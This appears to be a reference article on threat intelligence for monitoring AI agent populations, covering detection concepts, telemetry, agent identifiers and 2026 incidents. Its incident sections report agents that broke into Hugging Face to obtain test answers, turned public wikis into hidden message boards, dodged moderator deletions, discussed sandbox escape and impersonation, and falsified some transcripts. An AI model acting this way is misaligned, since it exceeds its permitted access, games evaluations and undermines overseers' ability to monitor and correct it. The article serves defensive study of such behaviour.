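# Threat intelligence for monitoring emergent behaviour in large populations of AI agents

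## Threat intelligence and populations of AI agents

Threat intelligence is the practice of collecting evidence about hostile activity on computer systems, working out who or what is behind it, and giving defenders information they can use. Governments, companies and specialist security firms all do it. Until recently they studied people and the software people wrote, but they now also study AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a shell or a messaging service. One operator can run thousands of agents at once, and agents that belong to different operators encounter each other on websites and in code repositories. What they do together may be harmless, may cause damage by accident, or may be part of an attack, and analysts often can't tell which from the records they have.

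### The intelligence cycle

Threat analysts work in a cycle. They begin with a question that somebody needs answered, such as whether a company's agents are passing messages through a system that nobody set up for messaging. They then collect telemetry, the records that systems keep of actions, requests, logins and messages. From those records they form a judgement with a stated confidence, and they report it to people who can act on it, such as an administrator who must decide whether to cut off a server. In the next round, the analysts use what those people find out to correct mistakes and look for the records they lacked.

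*Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, similarly advises organisations that exchange findings to set goals, list the sensors and tools that already produce useful records, note the gaps, decide what they may share and with whom, and withdraw anything that proves wrong. It reserves the word "intelligence" for information that someone has interpreted or enriched enough to support a decision. The term would cover a judgement that forty addresses in a list of ten thousand network addresses belong to one operator who targets software maintainers, but not the list itself.

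Revising threat intelligence matters more with agents than with human intruders. An operator can replace the model behind a whole group of agents overnight, and a description of normal behaviour based on the old model may no longer be accurate.

### Indicators, techniques and actors

An indicator is a trace, such as an address, a file or an account name, that points to known hostile activity. Johnson and colleagues distinguish it from an observable, which is any event on a network or system, benign or malicious. A login at three in the morning is an observable. It becomes an indicator once something ties it to an attack, such as the same account's use in an earlier break-in.

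Analysts usually describe an actor's characteristic behaviour in terms of tactics, techniques and procedures, or TTPs. The standard catalogue of these is ATT&CK, which the American research organisation MITRE began in 2013 for a project on detecting intruders already inside a network. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the reason for an action and a technique as the way of achieving that goal. For example, an intruder who wants access to credentials (the tactic) may copy them from a computer's memory or storage (the technique). The procedure is exactly how a particular intruder did this, including the scripting tool used.

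The current version of the catalogue dates from October 2026. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), its section for enterprise networks lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 178 named groups, and separate sections cover mobile devices and industrial control systems. MITRE draws mainly on published incident reports, so a new attack method tends to enter the catalogue only after someone has detected and reported it.

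A threat actor is the person, group or system believed to be responsible for hostile activity, and attribution is the judgement of who or what that is. Each step from indicator to actor requires more inference. An analyst can read an address directly from a log, but often has to connect several events to identify a technique. Naming an actor usually also requires evidence from outside the victim's records.

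A list of techniques also doesn't show how dangerous an actor is. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that the AI company Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, matched 13,873 observed actions to ATT&CK, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (r = 0.27), accounting for about 7% of the variation. The espionage campaign GTG-1002 scored 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts had used. It stood out because its operators had an agent chain the steps together, which had no entry in the version of ATT&CK then in force. MITRE has since added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques. The score is Anthropic's own measure, and the sample includes only accounts with enough detail to map, so the figures describe this group of offenders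 better than they describe attackers in general.

### The pyramid of pain

In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco ranked traces by how hard they are for an adversary to change, and called the ranking the pyramid of pain. *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1* (2015), from Sqrrl, where Bianco then worked, explains the levels. File hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents, are at the bottom because any change to the file changes them. TTPs are at the top because an adversary can change them only by learning to work differently.

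The table runs from the bottom of the pyramid to the top. Its cost estimates come from *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (2026). The last column is inferred from what each kind of trace consists of.

| Trace | Estimated time an adversary needs to change it | If agents rewrite their tools at every run |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes | Under an hour | Lost |
| Network (IP) addresses | 24 to 48 hours | Unaffected, but cheap to replace anyway |
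| Domain names | Minutes | Unaffected, but cheap to replace anyway |
| Patterns in network traffic | Days | Survive where the new tool communicates like the old one |
| Files and settings left on a machine | Days to weeks | Mostly lost |
| Tools | Weeks | Mostly lost |
| TTPs | Months | Mostly survive |

The pyramid is a rule of thumb, and the estimates do not follow its ranking exactly. Domain names rank above addresses because somebody has to register, pay for and host them, yet the estimated time to replace a domain name is shorter. Indicators higher in the pyramid are also harder for defenders to use. A security tool can load a list of hashes in seconds, but Sqrrl notes that TTPs become recognisable only after an analyst has pieced together the story of an attack.

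Some malware already rewrites itself with a model's help. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an experimental program, PROMPTFLUX, one version of which prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's entire source code every hour, so a hash would identify only one hour's copy. Another program, PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian state group APT28 used against targets in Ukraine, queried a model for document-collection commands while it ran instead of storing them in its code. By May 2026, the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing "industrial-scale" use of generative models by adversaries.

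Lists of known hashes, addresses and domains still block old threats in bulk and let a team search past logs once a campaign becomes public, as a security engineer argues in TechRadar's *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*. Virtualization Review's *Pyramid of Pain and AI* (2026) therefore goes a little too far in concluding that these indicators now go out of date before defenders can use them. But a detection programme can no longer rely on them alone.

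The upper levels remain more useful because an agent with newly written tools still has to find accounts, obtain credentials, move between machines and take data out. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Making Attacks Cheaper, Faster and More Covert, Says ReliaQuest*, the security company ReliaQuest reviewed recent incidents and found that AI had made attacks cheaper and faster without fundamentally changing how intruders work. Behaviour therefore remains a sound basis for detecting attacks.

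It is a weaker basis for naming the attacker. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) instructed one model, Claude Opus 4.6, to imitate five state-backed groups from Russia, China and North Korea, using instructions drawn from ATT&CK's public pages on those groups. The agents then attacked two simulated networks, each with an AI defender. In the ten runs on the enterprise network, all of which ended in a compromise, between 55% and 80% of the techniques observed appeared in the profile of the group that the agent was imitating. This is a generous measure, since a common technique counts as a match for every group that uses it, but it is enough to show that an agent can use a published profile to imitate a group. In eight of the ten runs, the agents also used the defenders' own management software against them. No profile included this, so the behaviour seems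 to have come from the model or its setup.

Defenders may be able to identify an attacking model by its habits. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built honeypots, which are decoy systems that lead intruders to reveal themselves. An attacking agent had to do something revealing, such as write a change record, before it could reach credentials it wanted. From these traces, the researchers identified the right model among 15 candidates about 90% of the time. They also identified the right harness, meaning the tools, instructions and control loop around the model, among four candidates in 92% of runs. Agents told to hide their identity gave false names, but their writing still helped identify the model.

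Such a trace can outlast a complete change of tools. But it is only evidence of which model and harness were used in an attack, and many people can run the same combination. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) covers intrusions by threat actors who used ARTEX and similar agent frameworks made for penetration testing, the authorised practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Recognising the same framework in two break-ins does not establish that the same actor was responsible for both.

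### Populations, swarms and emergent behaviour

An agent population consists of many agents that can affect one another, whether or not anyone meant them to. The coding agents that share a company's repository form a population, and so do the agents with accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Agents can affect one another without exchanging messages, as when one alters a file that others later read. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) counts such changes to a shared environment as interaction.

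A swarm is a narrower category, a group of agents that show coordinated behaviour towards a shared objective. Coordination means that agents adjust their actions to one another, with or without explicit messages. Coordination becomes collusion when it gives the agents an advantage that their developers or operators did not intend. Emergent behaviour is population behaviour that nobody specified and that arises from the agents' interactions. It can be useful. For example, agents that each delay their requests when a shared server slows down may end up taking turns, even though nobody wrote a rule for this.

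### Why safe agents can make an unsafe group

Most safety testing examines one agent at a time. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that good results from such tests may not carry over to groups of agents. They distinguish three kinds of failure by what the agents are trying to do. Agents with the same goal may fail to work together (miscoordination), and agents with different goals may obstruct or harm one another (conflict). Agents may also cooperate when people don't want them to, for example as competing sellers in a market (collusion).

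They add seven risk factors that can lead to any of these: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security. They use "emergent agency" to mean that a combination of harmless systems can have goals or capabilities that none of the systems has alone.

Part of the problem is that errors that are rare for one agent become likely across a large population. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in one run out of a thousand, a rate its operator finds acceptable. If a thousand such agents each run once, independently, the chance of at least one serious error is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. However, agents in a population are not independent. One may read another's faulty output and build on it. Copies of the same model may all fail on the same input, so their errors occur together.

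Dividing a harmful job among several agents creates a different difficulty, because a monitor that scores each agent separately may pass every part when none looks harmful alone. Schroeder de Witt lists such coordinated attacks among the threats that securing individual agents cannot address, and proposes multi-agent security as a separate field for threats that arise or grow through interaction. In one respect, his approach suits a security team better than a classification by the agents' goals, because telemetry contains actions and messages but no direct record of goals.

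By August 2026, there were results and incidents to compare with these arguments. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents which each accept human correction can form a group that does not. But Anderson also cites a comparison by Anthropic in which coordinated agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as agents working alone with the same amount of computation. Anderson suspects that coordination would help more in a real attack, where speed matters and one agent can build on what another has found. A group is therefore not always more dangerous than its members, but testing the members cannot establish that the group is safe.

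### Three sources of harm

When a population of agents does damage, a security team has to find out which of three things happened. People may have directed the agents, as when the GTG-1002 group divided a spying campaign among copies of Anthropic's Claude. Hostile content may have hijacked someone else's agents. QUIETVAULT, a credential-stealing program that Google Threat Intelligence Group observed in operations, used a written prompt to make AI tools on a victim's machine search for more secrets. Or the agents may have caused harm that nobody intended, as in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to a test they were taking.

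The team's response depends on whether people deliberately used agents to cause harm, an agent was hijacked, or the harm was unintended. In the first case, the team can block accounts, warn other likely targets and build a profile of the group. If an agent was hijacked, its owner is also a victim, and the urgent job is to find the hostile content before other agents read it. If the harm was unintended, there is no human attacker to look for, so the team goes to the developer or operator, who can stop the run and change the conditions that produced it.

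Established definitions only partly cover these cases. Johnson and colleagues adopt a definition of a threat as any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system, which includes accidents, but they describe threat actors as individuals and groups. Sources of harm can also combine. A person usually wrote the content that hijacks an agent, and the hijacked agent may pass it on to other agents that the writer never had in mind.

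All three can leave similar records, and so can ordinary work. DQ Channels' *Elastic threat report reveals how hackers exploit trusted software* reports that the security company Elastic found attackers running commands through AI applications that the victims had installed and trusted. An alert for every unusual action by such an application would give the team too many alerts to review, but trusting the application by default would let the intruder through.

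Coordination among agents does not by itself show that they are attacking something. Operators often want their agents to divide up a job, share notes and wait for one another. Agents can also appear to coordinate when they do not, because copies of one model with the same instructions tend to act alike. The strength of coordination as evidence depends on how much more common it is in attacks than in harmless work. Suppose one group of agents in a thousand is attacking something, every attacking group coordinates, and half of the harmless groups do too. Learning that a group coordinates then raises the probability that it is attacking from one in a thousand to about two in a thousand. An analyst therefore has to establish coordination and attack separately.

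## What defenders can record about agents, and who can see it

An agent's activity can leave records with the company that provides the model, the organisation that runs the agent, the platforms and shared services it uses, and any outside system it reaches. One company may fill several of these roles. In July 2026, OpenAI both provided the models and ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies and a group of outside investigators have published accounts of the incident, so readers can compare what each could see.

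| Observer | What it can usually record | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts, reasoning, requested tool calls, customer accounts and their network addresses | What happens outside the conversation with the model; work done with other companies' models |
| Organisation running the agents | Tasks, tool calls and their results, messages on its own systems, internal network requests | Reasoning that the provider withholds; what other organisations' agents are doing |
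| Platform or shared service | Accounts, posts, files, requests, addresses and times | The agents' instructions and reasoning; often, who runs them |
| Outside target | Logins, requests and commands on its own machines | The agents' task, their preparations elsewhere and their other victims |

### The model provider

A web server receives only an agent's request. The model's provider may also hold the prompt behind the request and the reasoning the model wrote before acting, which can help establish a motive. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which both study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging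 Face mainly to learn how an automated test scorer worked. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes agents looking for the test's solutions. The two accounts differ on the motive, even though both METR's investigators and OpenAI had access to the reasoning.

A small fraction of the agents' activity was also missing from the data. The investigators had to reconstruct timestamps, and they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. An operator should therefore keep a second record on a system that its agents cannot write to.

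Providers can also see things about hostile customers that the customers' victims cannot. In a report on a Russian influence campaign, OpenAI describes banning a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote prompts in Russian, asked for comments mostly in English, and told the model to hide any sign of Russian origin. People who read the comments on Substack or Facebook saw only the finished text. But OpenAI's own records covered only part of the campaign, because the users connected through VPNs, which hide a user's real address, and the articles on a website they promoted had not come from OpenAI's models.

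### The organisation running the agents

The operator knows what it asked each agent to do, so it can best judge whether an action is part of the job. It can log every tool call and result, and every message that passes through its own systems. But if it buys the model from another company, it may never receive the model's raw reasoning.

OpenAI had the records of both a provider and an operator, but it still took a week to connect its agents to the break-in. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using a software repository as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI began a new investigation after an alert on 19 July, and the next day its responders found Hugging Face credentials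 among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation. OpenAI's hostname and the same storage account had also appeared in that investigation.

OpenAI used to monitor models' reasoning mainly in internal coding, with less attention to research runs. It has since expanded the monitoring and estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company made this estimate itself, after it knew what to look for, but the estimate still suggests that the necessary evidence existed and that nobody was checking it in time.

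### Platforms and shared services

The people who run wikis, code repositories, storage services and hosted sandboxes can see agents from several operators side by side, which no single operator can do. Their records include accounts, posts, files, network addresses and timestamps, but not normally the instructions the agents were following.

People who study a platform from outside can see even less. In September 2026, volunteers searched the public web for places where agents had exchanged messages. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that they kept finding new sites. Nolan (2026) describes the agents as "seemingly built by OpenAI" in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. The volunteers could read the agents' posts but had to infer who was running the agents.

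A company can have the same difficulty with a service it runs itself. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for the software repository, by design, so a log that recorded only the credential could not separate one agent's requests from another's. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads in early July, after agents compromised the repository.

### The outside target

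The target of an attack sees the damage first-hand. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company noticed an intrusion because an AI-assisted system connected several warning signs in its security telemetry. Its staff then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events.

Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions over more than four days. The company recovered the actions from logs on an external code sandbox that the attacking agent had used, and matched them with logs from its own platform. The agents had first passed through other organisations' systems, and a target with only its own logs would have missed much of that stage.

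A target's logs don't contain the task the agent was given, so they may not show whether an intrusion came from a spy agency or a badly contained test.

### What an agent event should contain

An analyst can combine these partial records only if each event has certain fields. The invented example below shows a workable minimum for two copies of the same office agent running at once on separate tasks.

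| Field | First event | Second event |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:00:04 UTC | 10:00:09 UTC |
| Agent | report-writer 2.1 | report-writer 2.1 |
| Run | A | B |
| Parent agent | office-planner | office-planner |
| Tool | File reader | Web uploader |
| Resource touched | Customer list | Public file-sharing site |
| Source of the instruction | Parent agent | Parent agent |
| Result | File read | Press release uploaded |

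If the log had no run field and recorded only that the upload succeeded, it would appear to show one agent reading the customer list and, five seconds later, sending something to a public website. An analyst would reasonably suspect theft. The run field shows that one agent read the list and a different one made the upload.

The opposite mistake, treating two agents as one, matters more when defenders are looking for coordination. If run A leaves a note in a shared file and run B reads it, a log without run identities appears to show one agent reading its own notes, so defenders miss the exchange.

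A version number can't replace the run field. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a formal account of agent identity, calls such attributes partial identifiers, because two agents from one release share both a version tag and a fingerprint of the model's weights. Names that agents give themselves are also unreliable. METR's investigators at first took "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages for a stage of a project, but later learned that it was the name of an agent, and that a second agent had adopted it with a different ending. The system that starts a run should therefore assign the run's identity.

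The source of an instruction may be a user, another agent, or a web page the agent read. Without a record of the source, an analyst can't easily distinguish a hijacked agent from one doing what its owner asked. The result field shows whether an attempted action succeeded.

The most developed common format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for an agent's ID, name and version, for the conversation, for the model and its provider, and for the type of error if an operation fails. A "span" is the record of one operation. It can point to the span that started it, so an analyst can often identify the parent agent. The link is missing if the software doesn't pass this reference along when one agent launches another on a different system.

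Two organisations can follow the convention and still produce logs that are hard to combine. Every agent span must name the operation and the provider, but the agent and conversation IDs are required only where they apply or are available. Even the provider's name may be wrong, because several companies' models can share the same type of interface and the software records the most likely provider. Prompts and messages stay out of the log unless the operator opts in. This protects private data but removes much of the evidence about where an instruction came from. As of April 2026, most agent fields were still marked "Development".

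Existing software also has to adopt the format. A proposal from developers of the web publishing system Drupal, *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, describes a tag that is identical for calls by a parent agent and its sub-agents. Every program that reads the logs has to reconstruct the grouping itself, and one new kind of tag went into use before any existing program could read it. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that fitting each new agent framework to the conventions takes substantial engineering time. The project is testing whether agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the results.

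### Agent identifiers

Better logs help an operator follow its own agents, but they don't help a bank or a hospital find out whose agent has just contacted it. To address this, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed agent identifiers in May 2026. These are persistent credentials that agents attach to their traffic and that the recipient can check (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2026).

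The credential contains the agent's own identifier, which stays the same over time and across services. It also records which model the agent uses, what the agent may do, who developed it, who hosts it, who authorised it, and which agents it came from or has launched. A registry issues, maintains and revokes the identifiers.

The proposal explains verification with a fictional hospital whose agent submits insurance claims. The hospital registers the agent and receives a cryptographically signed token for it. The token names the hospital, the employee who delegated authority, and submitting claims as the only permitted activity. When the agent contacts an insurer, the insurer's server checks the signature against the registry and confirms that the identifier is still active. But a malicious prompt has hijacked the agent, and it begins asking for the patient's past insurance records. The insurer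 sees that this is outside the agent's permissions, blocks it, contacts the hospital and warns other healthcare organisations about that identifier.

The identifier exposes the hijacked agent in this example because the agent requests something it isn't allowed to have. If it had submitted a false claim, the request would have matched its permissions and the identifier would have raised no alarm. Mittelsteadt and colleagues accept that an identifier alone cannot distinguish a compromised agent from a legitimate one, and they value it mainly for the telemetry it creates. A service could learn how often a particular agent normally calls and which resources it uses, then notice changes. After an incident, investigators could look for the same identifier in several organisations' logs. Missing or invalid identifiers would also be informative, as would a sudden change in the proportion of traffic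 with an identifier.

An agent can keep the same identifier after its permissions expire. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends time-limited credentials that an agent cannot transfer, and a new check whenever a developer materially changes the underlying model. With that check, services would learn when the model behind a familiar agent had changed.

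A record of which agents act for whom can expose a company's business relationships and internal processes. Keeping that record for future investigations may also conflict with European data protection law, which requires organisations to hold no more personal data than they need. Cryptographic methods can prove that an agent has permission without revealing who gave it, but they add complexity and few organisations use them yet.

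Adoption may be harder still. Agent providers have little reason to issue identifiers until services read them, and services have little reason to read them until more agents carry them. Technical components already exist, including certificates that identify running software and "Agent Cards", files in which an agent publishes its name, skills and login requirements, both described in *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the standards. But competing formats have multiplied, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (October 2026) found that company platforms and security products increasingly issued identifiers under their own schemas. To encourage adoption, Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments to require or subsidise identifiers, starting with critical infrastructure, particularly healthcare and finance. The institute has also called for guidance on using identifiers to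 track the US government's own agents, according to PYMNTS's *IAPS Recommends Federal Action to Secure Frontier AI Models From Theft*.

### How much identifiers would catch

Signed identifiers would make impersonation much harder, because anyone can copy a name but only someone with the right private key can produce the signature. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that agents on the German wiki used 3,700 self-given names and discussed impersonating its moderators. In a simulation for *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), an outside attacker with no credentials failed 20% of the time when there was no defence, and only because the model happened to refuse. Requiring a signed identity stopped the attacker every time.

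That result applies to an attacker who has no credentials. The same design has separate checks for trust, for the software an agent runs and for each tool call, because an attacker may enrol normally or take over an enrolled agent. Credentials can also leak. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used credentials that real users had accidentally exposed on the internet, and an attacker with a stolen signing key would likewise be able to produce valid signatures.

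Hostile operators can avoid the identifier scheme by running a model on their own machines. Those who enrol can change identifiers often, so that no service builds up a long history on them. An agent using an ordinary web browser may look like a person, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect identifiers to be much weaker for such agents than for those that connect through programming interfaces.

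A missing identifier is more suspicious when fewer harmless agents lack one. Suppose one agent in a thousand is hostile and no hostile agent carries an identifier. If half of the harmless agents carry one, an agent without one still has only about a one in 500 chance of being hostile. If 95% of them do, the chance rises to about one in 50. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that benefits would begin once a plurality of agents had identifiers. That is plausible for tracking the enrolled agents, but a missing identifier would become a useful warning only at much higher adoption.

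External identifiers would probably have done little to stop the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not intend those agents to reach the public internet, so it would have had no reason to give them credentials for outside services. Giving each run its own credentials inside OpenAI would have been more useful, because responders could have told more quickly which agents were using the repository and what they were using it for.

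### Attacks spread over several vendors

Anthropic could study the GTG-1002 espionage campaign in detail because its operators used Anthropic's own agent. An attacker who divides the work among several companies' models leaves each company with records of only its part. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones and colleagues on generating malicious code, in which two models combined succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 3% for models used alone. They also cite a real campaign against the Mexican government that combined Anthropic's Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. If the attacker does part of the work with a downloaded model on their own hardware, no provider has a record of that part.

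Agents can also spread their activity across organisations without a human planner. The Hugging Face attack left traces at OpenAI, Hugging Face and a storage company that OpenAI does not name, and in an application that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal. Each party could have investigated its own part thoroughly without discovering the whole attack.

Organisations can pool such records through information exchanges, but they need details in common to match them. OpenAI and Hugging Face matched theirs through a few credentials, a hostname and a storage account, all of which an attacker can replace fairly easily. If the agents had used a different account and route for each stage, the two companies would have needed to compare behaviour and timing, which is slower and more likely to produce coincidental matches.

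## Finding communication channels that nobody planned

An unplanned channel is a shared resource that agents use to exchange messages, though nobody provided it for that purpose. In 2026, investigators found agents using wikis, text-sharing sites and code repositories this way. Such channels are easy to miss because the messages may appear in logs only as ordinary edits, uploads and new folders.

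### How a shared resource becomes a message board

A channel can begin when one agent leaves something, such as a page of useful links, for its own use or for nobody in particular. A second agent with the same task looks in the same place, finds the links and adds its own. As more agents do this, a convention forms. They copy one another's page titles, sign what they write, and start to post questions as well as results. An agent that starts later finds instructions and can join in without having to work out the convention itself.

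Biologists call coordination through traces in a shared environment stigmergy. The zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term for termites, which build by responding to what other termites have already built. Stigmergy suits agents that run only briefly, because their notes remain in the shared environment after they stop. Copies of one model also tend to look in the same places, so one copy has a good chance of finding a note that another left. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used the message board behind the Hugging Face intrusion. Redwood Research says roughly 1,200 agents used the board.

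Training may also play a part. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to reach objectives together. This training may make a model quicker to look for other agents' notes when it has no messaging tool, but it is conjecture that this happened in the 2026 incidents.

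### The DseWiki incident

In September 2026, a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had turned DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki, into a message board. The wiki was about 25 years old and had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers counted about 18,000 posts, most of them on DseWiki (*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, collusion.wiki). The posts carry about 3,700 names, but the number of agents could be higher or lower, because one agent can use several names and several agents can share one.

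As the researchers reconstruct it, the agents were working on a timed research task with several rounds of questions, usually five. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of more than 43 minutes in which it could search the web but did not know the next question. For later questions, an agent might have only about a minute. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so a note from an agent further ahead was very useful. The agents were supposed to read the web without writing to it, but they found a way around that restriction.

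Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that agents made test edits on one wiki on 11 May and began posting lists of links on another, DseWiki, on 24 May. On 2 June a human moderator noticed the pages and cleaned them up as spam. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week. By then they were writing to each other directly. They asked for answers, pooled results, tried to find out the next questions, and shared ways around their restrictions. One agent stored parts of a large American dataset on colleges and universities in compressed form across several pages.

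The moderator was still deleting pages in alphabetical order. On 19 June an agent noticed the order and made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ", so that it would be among the last deleted. Another notice warned readers about the deletions and named the page to try if the current one vanished. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from some final edits on a different topic on 1 and 2 July.

#### Linking the traffic to OpenAI

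DseWiki publicly logs its visitors' network addresses, so the researchers had evidence that normally only a platform's owner has. Of about 17,000 apparent agent edits on the wiki, 98.5% came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI uses to train and run models. Within minutes of an edit, the same page usually received a read request from an address that OpenAI lists for ChatGPT's page-fetching tool. The researchers counted 380,901 requests from that tool in June. From 21 June, visitors with human-like browsing patterns also arrived from 13 addresses in blocks registered to OpenAI, and the researchers attribute another 42 addresses to OpenAI employees because of similar behaviour. Many agents also gave themselves names such as "OpenAIResearcher".

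None of these traces is conclusive alone, because anyone can put "OpenAI" in a username, any company can rent machines from Azure, and any ChatGPT user can make the fetching tool visit a page. Together, they made it very likely that the agents ran on OpenAI's models, but an outside customer might still have been running them. collusion.wiki argues against that possibility. Six weeks of activity on this scale would have been unusual and expensive for an outsider, the researchers could not find the questions in any public test, and OpenAI's safeguards for customers would probably have blocked at least one of the methods the agents tried.

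Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters published the story. The company called it an instance of misalignment, meaning that an AI system failed to follow human intentions, but did not say in its statement what it had known or when.

Other parts of the account remain inference. The researchers could not tell whether the task belonged to training or testing. They think OpenAI employees found the wiki and stopped the agents, because the edits ended a day after the first visits from OpenAI's addresses. That is reasonable, but the run could also have been scheduled to end then. The researchers saw only what the agents posted, not the agents' reasoning, which OpenAI holds.

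It is also unclear how so many agents arrived at the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that if the agents were in training, it may have rewarded earlier agents for using the site, so that later ones started out knowing where to look. A simpler possibility is that a model can identify likely sites from general knowledge. The researchers found DseWiki partly by asking Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, what kinds of public software such agents might be able to write to. It suggested forums, bulletin boards and early wikis. When asked for examples, its second wiki was the software that DseWiki appears to use. This is weak evidence, because the researchers had already told Kimi what to look for, but it does mean that the agents need not have learned about the site in training.

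#### Further sites

The sites that volunteers found within days included a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Nolan describes close to 30 edits there between May and July in which agents left links to help each other. On simple text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University logged tens of thousands of agent requests for one campus news address, and the agents' queries for FBI crime data were readable in the log. That makes the log a possible channel, but readable queries alone don't establish that any agent meant them as messages.

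In September, CPO Magazine reported that agents had carried out an extended campaign against the statistics website of UN Trade and Development, and that an OpenAI agent had breached Australia's national health portal in June. Investigators looking for communication channels may therefore also find intrusions, and need to record the two separately.

### Messages between test runs on GitHub

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar exchange in its own tests. In July 2026 it set seven models a cybersecurity challenge in 122 separate runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they could reach public websites without escaping from anything. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also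 left instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them.

AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Most came from a sustained effort by a single agent, which also tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, so the figures are weak evidence of how often agents in separate runs would find each other. But they show that agents can do so without a shared internal system. A company that looked for messages only on its own servers would have missed these messages.

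AISI's security monitoring raised the alarm when it flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The messages themselves did not trigger the alarm. Staff then found the malicious code proposal and reviewed the full set of runs. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute has since tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests while they run, and resumed most of its evaluations.

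### Talos's catalogue of working methods

Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat intelligence group, studied the OpenAI-linked activity for habits that defenders might recognise elsewhere. *The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026) describes agents that probed persistently, divided up work, labelled themselves, stored results where they would last, and acted in bursts followed by pauses. The agents were trying to complete their tasks under tight constraints and kept adapting when blocked. Fetterman does not treat their methods as signs of malicious intent.

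The DseWiki records contain likely examples of most of these habits. The test edits of 11 May, made on another wiki almost two weeks before the first successful post on DseWiki, look like probing. Agents divided the work by pooling answers to questions that several of them faced, and the compressed college data is a stored result.

An analyst can use the labels agents give themselves to see which agent was working on what, but these labels can also mislead. In a name such as "OAIResearchMar26", the words reflect the agent's task, but the test apparently assigned the date at random. An analyst who took it for the day of the activity would look in the wrong month's logs.

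Fetterman links the bursts and pauses to reasoning loops, in which an agent acts, stops to work out what to do next, and acts again. But the timing on DseWiki may have come from the task, which alternated long breaks with very short periods for answering. People working to the same timetable would probably have posted in bursts too. Before using such a rhythm to identify agents, an analyst should compare it with the task's schedule.

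Fetterman says some of these habits may carry over to purpose-built attack tools, but attackers largely use their own infrastructure instead of public websites, which removes some of the traces. Hunting on wikis and repositories therefore works better for finding improvising agents than prepared attackers.

### What CAIRN does

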